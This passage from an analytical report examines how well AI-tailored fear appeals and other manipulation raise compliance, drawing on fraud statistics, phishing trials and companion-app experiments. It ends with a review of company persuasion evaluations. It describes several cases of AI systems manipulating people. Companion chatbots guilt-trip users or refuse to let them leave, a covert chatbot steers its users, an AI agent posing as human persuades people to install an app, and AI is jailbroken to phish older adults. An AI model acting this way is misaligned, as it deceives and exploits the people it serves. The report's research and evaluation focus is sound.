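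Fear was not the covert chatbot's assigned strategy, and the chatbot had to wait for an opening, such as a conversation about the economy. Few people regularly discuss basic income with a chatbot. Someone who keeps raising the same worry about their health or savings would give a covert persuader many more openings, but would also have more chances to notice that the chatbot always recommends the same thing.

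## Scams, companion apps and advertising: what deployed systems show

Experiments provide little evidence about intense fear when a lot is at stake, because researchers cannot ethically take people's savings or convince them that a relative has been kidnapped. Criminals do both, so fraud reports provide some of the missing evidence, as do audits of commercial chatbots and leaked company documents. But these sources seldom include a control group, and many of the messages they describe don't use fear.

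### Threats, false dangers and false promises

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). The table shows five types of fraud, with averages calculated from the FBI's totals. The second column is a rough classification because the FBI sorts frauds by the criminal's story, not by the emotion it exploits.

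| Type of fraud | Main means of influence | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Coercive threat | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
| Impersonating officials | Coercive threat or deceptive fear appeal | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Romance and family emergencies | Affection, or fear for a relative | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Tech support | Deceptive fear appeal | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
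| Investment | Promise of profit | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |

Coercive threats include sextortion (more than 75,000 submissions), in which criminals typically threaten to publish intimate pictures. A typical tech support scam is an entirely false fear appeal, in which the caller warns of a nonexistent virus and offers an easy way to remove it. People who impersonate officials use both coercive threats and false fear appeals. Some threaten victims with arrest unless they pay, while others warn that thieves are about to empty the victim's account and offer to keep the money safe. The FBI's figures do not separate the two.

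Investment fraud, which mainly offers people something they want, causes by far the largest losses. This does not show that fear persuades less well than hope, because average losses depend on how much time criminals spend on each victim and how much they ask for, as well as how persuasive they are. An extortionist can send the same threat to thousands of strangers, most of whom pay nothing. The FBI describes cryptocurrency investment scams, by contrast, as long-term operations that win the victim's trust and then encourage larger and larger payments.

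AI's contribution is even harder to see. Only 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, of which $632 million went to investment fraud. Just 260 complaints about criminals posing as officials mentioned AI, and the average loss in these was slightly higher than in all complaints of that type ($27,200 against $24,600). The FBI notes that many victims of investment scams do not realize how far AI may be involved. People who lose more may also look harder at how they were deceived, and so be more likely to notice AI. The difference in losses could therefore arise even if AI made no fraud more persuasive.

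### Missing denominators

To calculate how often a frightening call works, one needs to know how many people received it. Nobody counts the calls that people hang up on and forget. If every complaint came from someone who had lost money, the number of complaints would be

complaints = attempts × success rate × reporting rate

In practice some people also report attempts that failed, which makes the success rate harder still to recover.

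Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) reports that complaints about these scams rose 88 percent, from about 17,300 in 2024 to nearly 32,500 in 2025. Any of the three factors could have produced this increase. For example, if criminals had doubled their attempts, complaints would have risen this much even if each attempt had become 6 percent less likely to work. Cheap AI could cause this pattern of more victims but a slightly lower rate of compliance.

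People over 60 filed 2,856 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2023, 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. More convincing emails can't plausibly explain a 17-fold rise in two years. Criminals must have sent many more emails, victims must have changed how they report scams, or the FBI must have changed how it classifies complaints.

Under-reporting also affects some crimes more than others. AARP, an American organization for older people, says victims often don't report fraud. The FBI says that shame, fear and confusion often keep sextortion victims from asking for help. If the most frightened people are the least likely to complain, the statistics underestimate how often the most frightening threats succeed. Financial losses are also an incomplete measure, because a sextortion criminal may want more pictures instead of money.

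The FBI complaints also lack an untargeted comparison. A victim may remember that the caller knew her grandson's name, but the FBI has no matched group of people who received the same call without the name. The complaints show that frightened people sometimes hand over very large sums, but not how much of that compliance came from tailoring.

### Cloned voices

A family-emergency call is the clearest case of a fear appeal tailored to one person. The caller says that a relative has had an accident or is in jail, and that money will solve the problem. With voice cloning, the request seems to come from the relative. The FBI calls these "distress" scams, and victims reported losing over $5 million to them in 2025, less than 1 percent of the losses in complaints that mention AI. In a false kidnapping, the caller instead makes a coercive threat, claiming to hold the relative and demanding a ransom.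 In 2025, the FBI warned the public about criminals who use altered pictures or videos as "proof of life" in these schemes.

The low total could mean that the scam seldom works, that few criminals try it, or that few victims report it. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) provide a compliance rate, though only for hypothetical calls. They gave each of 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of one scam call and asked whether they would comply, and 16.5 percent said they would or might.

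The most successful call used a cloned voice to imitate a sister in distress. The team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that 36.1 percent of people would or might have complied with it. The odds ratios in that summary imply roughly 10 percent for a call about a credit card account. This difference fits Keller and Lehmann's result for messages about harm to friends and family.

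A donation request read by a human, with no relative in danger, reached 32.6 percent compliance. If the study's 37 conditions were equally large, each had about 110 people, and the difference in compliance between the distress call and the donation request has an interval of about −9 to 16 percentage points. Fear for a relative may therefore have raised compliance a good deal or not at all. The calls also differed in voice, story and request, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of fear.

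Compliance with real calls could be higher or lower than these answers suggest. Participants lose nothing by answering "unsure", which counts here as possible compliance and inflates the figures. But they were judging a researcher's recording, presumably not in their own sister's voice. Someone who hears what sounds like their sister crying may panic, or may phone her to check. *It Really Worked!* describes a study that used cloned voices of relatives and friends, with calls that appeared to come from trusted numbers. Its 14 participants were enough to learn what such a call is like, but too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

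Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main risk at present is cheap automation, not superhuman persuasion. They estimate that a human caller on American wages would lose scammers $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would earn them $1 to $3. This comparison may exaggerate AI's advantage, since scammers don't have to pay American wages. The FBI says that the gangs behind many cryptocurrency scams in Southeast Asia use victims of human trafficking as forced labor.

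### Phishing emails with a known number of recipients

A phishing email is designed to trick the recipient into opening a link or giving away information. Researchers can send harmless imitations and count the clicks. Unlike crime statistics, these trials record how many people received the message, so researchers can calculate the share who fell for it.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reported an early trial in which click rates were 19 to 28 percent for ordinary phishing emails and 30 to 44 percent for GPT-4's emails. Emails that people had designed using expert rules did much better, at 69 to 79 percent.

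By the following year, AI had caught up with human experts at writing phishing emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups. The click rates were 12 percent for an ordinary phishing email, 54 percent for an email by human experts, 54 percent for emails that an AI system wrote for each person, and 56 percent when a human could correct the AI's work.

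The 42-point gap between the AI emails and the ordinary email includes the advantage of any well-written, relevant message, because the ordinary email was adapted spam. The comparison with the experts is more useful for judging tailoring, because they sent the same email to everyone in their group, while the AI system fitted each message to the recipient's work and interests. The additional tailoring produced no more clicks, but with about 25 people in each group, the interval for that difference runs from about −28 to 28 points, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial gain.

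About 40 percent of those who explained their reaction to an AI-written email said that personalization had made them trust it, compared with about 20 percent for the experts' email. Yet the click rates were almost identical. The same offer of research work may already have suited nearly everyone in a university audience, so tailoring it to individuals could add little.

A much larger field experiment, on 7,700 people, found that AI-personalized emails raised click rates by a factor of 2.4, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, an account by BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutes involved. The account also describes them as three times as effective as generic emails. Fame Systems (2026), a security company, reports that the recipients were employees of a German university and that the generic emails had a click rate of 3.9 percent. These figures imply a rate of about 9 to 12 percent for the personalized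 emails. On the threshold assumption used earlier, that is a *d* of 0.4 to 0.6, several times the gain of 0.12 from true tailoring in the better of the two charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues.

The most likely reason is that personal details in a phishing email help convince the recipient that it is genuine. Someone reading a charity's post already accepts that it comes from a charity, but someone reading an unexpected email has to decide whether to believe it. A correct name or project makes the sender falsely appear to have a connection to the recipient. This tailoring increases compliance by deceiving people about the source, without making any danger more frightening. A chatbot that someone already uses and trusts would gain less from it.

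In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. Each additional level raised the odds that people said they would click by 28 percent, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only about 7 points out of 100. Participants knew that all the emails were fake, so the study measured plausibility more than compliance.

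Their explanations show why extra detail can fail. Details that matched someone's role and routines made an email more credible, while incorrect or vague ones raised suspicion, as did a request through an unusual channel. Among people who did not intend to click, greater personalization also led to fewer reports and more deletions. If people behave the same way at work, complaint statistics will under-represent the best-tailored attacks.

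*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a trial that is often cited as evidence that AI can exploit vulnerable people. The trial sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club. Twelve people clicked, which is 11 percent of the volunteers (interval about 6 to 18 percent) but only 4.5 percent of the emails. Reuters, which partnered on the trial, cites an average of 5.8 percent for simulated phishing emails that companies sent to their own staff (*We set out to craft a phishing scam*).

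The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI emails did better than human ones or whether older people are more susceptible than younger ones. Reporters selected the nine emails that seemed most likely to work, which would raise the rate. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have lowered the rate.

Judging by the published examples, the trial did not test fear either. The emails Reuters describes offered discounts or invited people to learn about a charity, just as the sample emails in the 2024 trial offered research work. They succeeded through plain deception. A frightening email might do better, but it might also make people suspicious, because they have heard many warnings about messages that demand urgent action.

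### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 farewells from each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user, and sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

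- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34 percent of manipulative replies)
- implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21 percent)
- pressing the user to answer a question (20 percent)
- hinting at something the user will miss (16 percent)
- describing physical restraint or refusing permission to leave (13 percent)
- ignoring the goodbye (3 percent)

Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies used at least one tactic, with individual apps ranging from 13.5 to 59 percent. The sixth, a wellness app, never used any. These figures measure how often the apps use these tactics, and they show that such replies are common in products people use but not inevitable.

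To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
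|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "Leaving too soon" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Hurt feelings | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The researchers report an increase of up to 14 times, but the comparison is with a control group in which most people sent nothing more. In absolute terms, the most effective reply gained a little over three messages and 82 seconds. Part of that gain may not require manipulation, because a hint or a question invites an answer more than an ordinary farewell does. A control group that received a friendly, neutral question would have shown how much the emotional pressure added.

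None of the five replies is a fear appeal in the sense used here. Researchers call the hint "fear of missing out," but it withholds a small reward and describes no danger. The reply about hurt feelings resembles an appeal to guilt, although guilt did not explain why people stayed. Restraint is the closest to coercion, although a chatbot cannot physically hold anyone. The replies were also the same for everyone, so the experiment provides no evidence about tailoring.

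The study is relevant mainly because it shows that short-term compliance and backfire can happen together. People who received the restraint message stayed four times as long as the control group, but those who read it were much more inclined to abandon the app. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, which fits reactance theory. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. Some complained, and many were just being polite. A company that measured success by the number of messages would count all of this as success.

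The hint kept people longest without increasing their wish to stop using the app, although they rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so De Freitas and colleagues conclude that it doesn't depend on building a relationship. A system that learned which replies keep people talking might therefore learn to appeal to curiosity before it learned to appeal to fear.

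### Facebook and insecure teenagers

*Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (The Australian, May 1, 2017) described a confidential 23-page Facebook document about users as young as 14. Two of the company's Australian executives wrote it, according to The Next Web's *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads* (2017), and Press Gazette reported that it was for a bank that advertised on Facebook. The document reportedly explained how Facebook could use posts, pictures and activity to work out in real time when young people felt "anxious," "worthless" or "a failure," and so identify when they needed "a confidence boost."

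SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017) reported that Facebook had confirmed the document was real. The company told The Australian that it had opened an investigation into a "process failure" and would improve its oversight.

The document is evidence that people at Facebook considered emotional states worth detecting and describing to an advertiser. It also concerns tailoring to temporary moods, which most experiments ignore. Matz and colleagues, for example, matched advertisements to lasting personality traits. A persuader who can detect moods could choose when to send a message as well as what to put in it, and might find a usually calm person easier to frighten on a bad day.

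But the published extracts do not show how accurately Facebook identified these moods, whether the bank used them, or whether any teenager bought something as a result. To measure the effect of targeting, Facebook would have had to randomly assign teenagers to see the same advertisement at either an insecure moment or an ordinary one, then compare what they did. The phrase "confidence boost" also suggests reassurance rather than a threat, like the phone advertisement that offered safety to neurotic people.

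### Whether averages hide a few people who comply heavily

A small group could suffer enormous losses even if the average effect in laboratory experiments looks harmless. If a tailored fear appeal has no effect on 99 people in 100 but raises the hundredth person's chance of complying by 50 percentage points, the average gain is half a point. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group and a compliance rate of about 20 percent would almost certainly miss that effect, because its margin of error is 3.5 points. Researchers would need about 100,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

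The fraud figures do show that losses are concentrated. Among the 201,266 people over 60 who complained to the FBI in 2025, 12,444 (6 percent) lost more than $100,000 each, so together they lost at least $1.2 billion, or at least 16 percent of the group's total. An extreme example is the gold courier scam, in which victims of fake officials or technicians hand cash or precious metals to a courier. About 725 complaints accounted for $311.8 million, an average of $430,000. If all of these were filed under the two main categories, they made up less than 1 percent of the complaints in those categories but about 11 percent of the losses.

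Losses can be concentrated in a small group even if its members are no easier to frighten than anyone else. A wealthy victim can lose more than a poor one after the same lapse. In the sextortion complaints, the average reported loss rose from about $115 among people under 20 to about $2,400 among those over 60, which may largely reflect how much money they had. Criminals also return to people who have paid once, so one success can lead to many payments. Heavy losses don't require fear either, since people over 60 lost an average of about $208,000 in investment frauds.

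Better evidence would come from testing whether the same people comply repeatedly with different messages. The trial with older adults came close to this, because many volunteers received more than one email. Its 12 clicks came from 12 different people, but each click immediately opened a page explaining that the email was part of a study, which would have made that person more careful with the next one. One person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had nearly lost $200 in a real scam the previous Christmas. He told Reuters that he couldn't explain why he had clicked on an offer of discounts he didn't need.

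## An estimate of the gain in compliance

Researchers have measured the effects of fear, tailoring and AI writing separately, so any estimate of the total gain has to combine results from different people, topics and requests. The illustrative calculation below does this, using some measured inputs and some assumed ones. It is mainly useful for showing which inputs matter.

### From effect size to compliance

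The conversions from *d* in earlier sections assumed that people act once an underlying inclination passes a threshold. If inclinations follow a bell curve and a message raises everyone's inclination by *d* standard deviations, then

new rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old rate) + *d*)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point, and Φ⁻¹ finds the point for a given share. Suppose 10 percent of people comply with a plain message. Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28, and adding 0.29, the average effect of fear appeals in the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, gives −0.99. Φ(−0.99) is 16.1 percent, the estimated compliance with a fear appeal. The table shows the same calculation for other starting rates and for the smaller effect in samples of the general population.

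| Compliance with a plain message | With average fear appeal (*d* = 0.29) | With general-population effect (*d* = 0.14) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| 50% | 61.4% | 55.6% |

The same effect can therefore look large or small. With *d* = 0.29, compliance more than doubles from a starting rate of 1 percent, but only one extra person in 90 complies. If the starting rate is 50 percent, one extra person in nine complies, although compliance rises by less than a quarter.

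Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, tested this formula on ten trials of antipsychotic drugs with 4,278 patients. They compared its predictions with the share of patients who improved, using 36 combinations of drugs, symptom scales and definitions of improvement. The formula's prediction fell within the 95 percent interval of the observed result in 35 of the 36, compared with 20 for a rival method that ignores the starting rate. The test provides little evidence about very rare responses, because when only 1 percent of patients on a placebo met the definition of improvement, the observed result was too imprecise to test the prediction. Many fraudulent messages probably start from a compliance rate of 1 percent or less.

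Two recent AI experiments suggest that the formula can also be badly wrong. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes to basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, and the share of people on the chatbot's side of a specific proposal rose by 21 percentage points. For an effect of that size, the formula predicts a rise of at most 14 points, whatever the starting rate. Many people may have been close to changing sides, or their views on the proposal may have been easier to change than their answers to the other questions in the attitude scale. In the second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The formula predicts at most 6 more signatures per 100 people for that effect, but the actual gain was 19.7. An effect on attitudes is therefore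 a poor estimate of the effect on the inclination to act. The average of 0.29 mixes attitudes, intentions and behavior, so the compliance figures could be too low as well as too high.

### Adding tailoring and AI

The average gain from tailoring, given earlier as *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*, can be added to the effect of fear if the gain from a right guess (*g*) and the loss from a wrong one (*l*) are in standard deviations. If the chance of a right guess (*q*) is 0.7 and both *g* and *l* are 0.10, the average gain is 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.04. The combined effect of fear and tailoring is then 0.33, which raises compliance from 16.1 percent with a generic fear appeal to 17.1 percent. If every guess were right, compliance would rise to 18.6 percent, so wrong guesses remove more than half of the possible gain.

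The assumed gain of 0.10 is close to the 0.12 that Caffier and colleagues found in the better of their two charity experiments. The chance of 0.7 is optimistic for a system that infers personality from text, but the inference is easier when a user talks openly about a worry. The loss is the least certain input. False tailoring hardly reduced donations compared with a generic post in the better charity experiment, but in the other, people rated the AI's falsely tailored posts 0.34 standard deviations less persuasive than its generic ones.

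Tailoring helps the persuader only if *q* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). If the gain and loss are equal, the system has to be right more than half the time. If the loss is 0.34 and the gain is 0.10, it has to be right more than 77 percent of the time. A persuader whose system is right 70 percent of the time would then do better to send everyone the generic message.

The remaining part is the gain from replacing a human writer with AI. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues estimated this gain at 0.02, with an interval that includes zero. Adding it brings the combined effect to 0.35 and compliance to 17.6 percent.

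*Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses*, a guide for medical researchers, cites evidence that most people understand such results best as counts. Of 100 people, 10 would comply with the plain message, 16 with a generic fear appeal, 17 with one tailored by a human, and 17 or 18 with one tailored by an AI. With the general-population effect of 0.14, the figure for the AI-tailored appeal would be 14.

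### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from 10 percent compliance with a plain message.

| Changed assumption | Combined *d* | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 17.6% |
| The system always infers the right anxiety | 0.41 | 19.2% |
| Fear has reached a plateau, so right guesses gain nothing | 0.28 | 15.8% |
| The persuader offers a convincing remedy instead of a tailored danger | 0.45 | 20.3% |
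| The remedy looks difficult | 0.15 | 12.9% |
| Recipients have become used to such warnings | 0.08 | 11.5% |
| Repeated contact makes people more willing to take advice | 0.67 | 27.0% |
| One person in 20 is highly susceptible (*d* = 2) | varies | 20.5% |
| The fear appeal is one standard deviation weaker than average | −0.15 | 7.6% |
| The fear appeal is one standard deviation stronger than average | 0.85 | 33.3% |

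The last two rows have the widest range. They assume that the true effects of fear appeals vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.5, an estimate that is probably somewhat too high. Much of this variation comes from topics, audiences and requests that a persuader may be unable to change. Even so, the choice of message and request appears to matter far more than knowing the recipient better. If guesses about the recipient were always right instead of right half the time, compliance would rise only from 16.6 to 19.2 percent.

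If the effect of fear plateaus, tailoring the danger makes the message slightly worse than a generic AI-written fear appeal (16.6 percent), because wrong guesses still do harm and right ones no longer help. The persuader would then do better to work on the remedy. The 20.3 percent estimate assumes no tailoring and uses the average effect of fear appeals that include an efficacy statement (0.43). Tailoring the remedy to the individual might raise compliance further, but that would require an action that is convincing and also serves the persuader. If people think the action is difficult, the effect of fear may fall to about 0.09, the average that Bigsby and Albarracín found for such messages.

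Repeated contact could help or hurt. In three older experiments in the collection by Tannenbaum and colleagues, some people saw a fear appeal once and others saw it several times. Horowitz's experiment found an effect of 0.37 after one exposure and 0.10 after several. Skilbeck and colleagues found −0.99 after one and −1.23 after several, and Kirscht and Haefner found 0.22 after one, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. In an average that gives larger experiments more weight, repetition reduced the effect by about 0.27, which is nearly the average effect of a fear appeal. But the groups had only 27 to 60 people each, and the interval around this estimate runs from a reduction of 0.77 to an increase of 0.22.

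The optimistic estimate, from the persuader's point of view, comes from Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of relationship advice. Willingness to take the chatbot's advice rose by 0.08 standard deviations per session, or 0.32 between the first day and the fifth, with or without personalization. This exaggerates the likely gain in compliance because participants reported their own willingness and the standard deviation leaves out lasting differences between them.

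Asking again can also raise the number of people who eventually comply, even if no single request becomes more persuasive. If every request had an independent 17.6 percent chance of success, 62 percent of people would comply with at least one of five. The same calculation gives 41 percent for a plain message, so much of the increase would come from asking five times. Requests to the same person are unlikely to be independent, because someone who has refused once is more likely than average to refuse again. If people's inclinations did not change, repeating the same message would not raise compliance.

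A highly susceptible minority raises average compliance only slightly. In the table, compliance among the susceptible 5 percent rises from 10 to 76 percent, but the overall rate is 3 points higher than in the main calculation.

### Why the parts may not add

The three effects probably overlap, whereas adding them assumes that each works equally well regardless of the others. A letter that mentions the recipient's street may frighten people because it is personal, so it would add less for someone already alarmed by a generic warning. A fact about the street also adds information, which AI-written messages tend to include anyway.

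The petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how much the effects of different strategies can overlap. The gains from the seven separate strategies add up to more than 120 percentage points, but a combined gain can't exceed 100. A model that could use all seven gained only 2.5 points more than the best single strategy. Most of each gain probably came from something the conversations had in common, such as the request to sign.

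The effects could also strengthen one another. If people ignore a danger until it seems to apply to them, tailoring could make an otherwise ineffective fear appeal work. If tailoring doubled the effect of fear from 0.29 to 0.58, instead of adding 0.04, compliance would be about 25 percent with the small gain from AI. That is higher than 17.6 percent, but most people would still refuse.

### The rate per person and the number of victims

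The number of people who comply is the number reached multiplied by the compliance rate. Suppose a fraudster sends 10,000 plain messages and 1 percent of recipients comply, producing 100 victims. AI-tailored fear appeals would raise the rate to about 2.4 percent, or 240 victims. If AI also made it affordable to send a million messages, there would be 24,000 victims, 240 times the original number. Volume would account for a factor of 100 and persuasion for only 2.4. Most of the gain from persuasion comes from using fear at all, which human fraudsters can already do. Even if the volume of messages made people so suspicious that only 0.5 percent would comply with a plain message, a million tailored fear appeals would still produce about 13,000 victims.

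The same arithmetic applies to beneficial messages. Furukawa and Leucht point out that an antidepressant with an advantage of only 0.2 over current treatment could bring at least 100,000 more people into remission in Japan, where about two million people take antidepressants each year.

Criminals can benefit from holding more conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams that lead victims into fake investments, estimates that about 87 percent of the workers handle repetitive text conversations. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. The gangs had not fully automated the work, partly because trafficked workers still cost less than AI models. The gangs also drop people who have little money, reply rarely or stay doubtful. This raises the success rate among the remaining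 targets without making any message more persuasive, and cheaper conversations would let criminals screen more people.

A chatbot that has to wait for people to bring up a suitable subject will have a harder time reaching them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. The estimated effect among those who did was only 0.068 standard deviations, so lack of opportunity explains only part of the weak result. Personal fears might provide more openings, since everyday money and work came up in 4.5 percent of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration.

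### The case for a much larger effect

All these estimates could be too low for a chatbot that someone has used for months. It might remember which worries keep coming back, change its approach after each reply, and give warnings that the person trusts as they would a friend's. Experiments that use one message or one conversation would miss a gain that depends on all three.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports an experiment in which 22 people spent a week texting two partners, a human and an AI agent that posed as human. Both partners tried to build trust through emotional support, using methods from real scams. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent and the human 18 percent, a difference equivalent to a *d* of about 0.8. If a long relationship with an AI added that much to the average effect of a fear appeal, compliance would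 rise from 10 percent to about 42 percent.

The experiment cannot support such a large figure by itself. If the two results are treated as separate groups, the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 54 percentage points. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some people may just have preferred the productivity app. Nobody received the request without a week of contact, so the experiment cannot show how much the relationship contributed. It also tested affection and attention, not fear.

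The evidence on memory is weaker. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations later accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions in a separate task (*d* = 0.17). The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not correct it for the number of tests. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults that varied memory and how strongly the AI sought a relationship. As Akbulut and colleagues summarize it, memory made people more likely to see the AI as a friend but did not make it more appealing or affect their social and emotional health, and none of these outcomes measures compliance.

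Live adaptation has more support, although its extra effect may be modest. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that conversations with an AI changed people's answers to reasoning questions much more often than a fixed hint that only stated an answer. But a conversation also contains arguments that the hint lacks. The model that could switch among all the petition strategies is a closer test of adaptation, and it beat the best fixed strategy by the 2.5 points mentioned above.

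People may trust an AI without a long relationship. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants relied heavily on the AI from the start, and a record of good advice did little to increase this. They lost trust when they learned that its advice was wrong. Participants who found out after each answer whether it was correct followed a consistently helpful AI 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong AI still persuaded people 48 percent of the time. People who receive fear appeals often get no feedback either. Someone who buys a lock after a false warning about burglars, and is never burgled, may conclude that the lock worked.

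## What persuasion evaluations should measure

AI companies and outside researchers already test models for manipulation. Most of their tests count how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and a few measure whether those tactics work. None of the tests described here separates the effect of fear from the effect of tailoring, so a developer who ran them all still wouldn't know how much more persuasive a tailored fear appeal is than a plain message.

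### What AI companies test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and would likely cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory. In April 2026 it added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, though this tier covers only weapons and models that might undermine human control.

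*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organization GovAI, points out that Google DeepMind has not specified when or how it will involve outside experts. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests of both propensity and persuasive effect. To measure propensity, the company had a chatbot play a user with a decision to make and counted the manipulative tactics Gemini used on it. To measure persuasive effect, it recruited 610 people. Some talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while the others read flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models were more persuasive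 than the flashcards on most measures of belief and behavior, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for a change in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 30 percent of the people who read flashcards changed their minds, that ratio would mean that 61 percent of those who talked to the model did. The company still placed the model below its alert threshold, which gives warning before a model reaches the critical level. The ratio probably overstates the model's manipulative ability, because it is the highest of several and includes the advantage of a conversation over flashcards.

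Neither test isolates the effect of fear or of tailoring. Gemini could use any of the tactics on its list, and the company did not compare messages matched to a person's own worries with messages matched to someone else's.

OpenAI also used to track persuasion, as one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It removed persuasion in a revision announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions. Thezvi found the argument unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk.

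Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Because the framework no longer has a persuasion category, the result of a persuasion test cannot trigger that rule.

Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit new Californian and European rules. The framework names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and describes tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for the other three, but not for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after deployment may address this risk better than testing beforehand, so it does not commit to measuring either propensity or persuasive effect before release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after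 the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the reason was a model that had neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Monitoring suits the examples OpenAI gives, influence operations and election interference, because their harm depends on who runs them and how many people they reach. It is less useful for personal fear appeals. A company can see its chatbot warn someone about burglars, but it usually can't see whether that person then buys a lock, or know whether they would have bought one anyway. The company could learn more by filtering out exaggerated dangers for a random half of users and comparing what the two halves do. This would raise fewer ethical objections than most experiments on manipulation, since the filter can only reduce manipulation.

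OpenAI's definition of severe harm also fits fraud poorly. It includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Americans reported losing about $2 billion to tech support scams in 2025, but those losses were spread across tens of thousands of separate complaints.

Other developers have addressed the subject. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cybersecurity in its assessment of dual-use capabilities.

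### Willingness to persuade

FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tests whether models agree to persuade people of harmful things. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation. One model is told to argue for a claim, a second plays the person it is supposed to convince, and a third judges whether the first made an attempt. The claims range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and support for terrorism.

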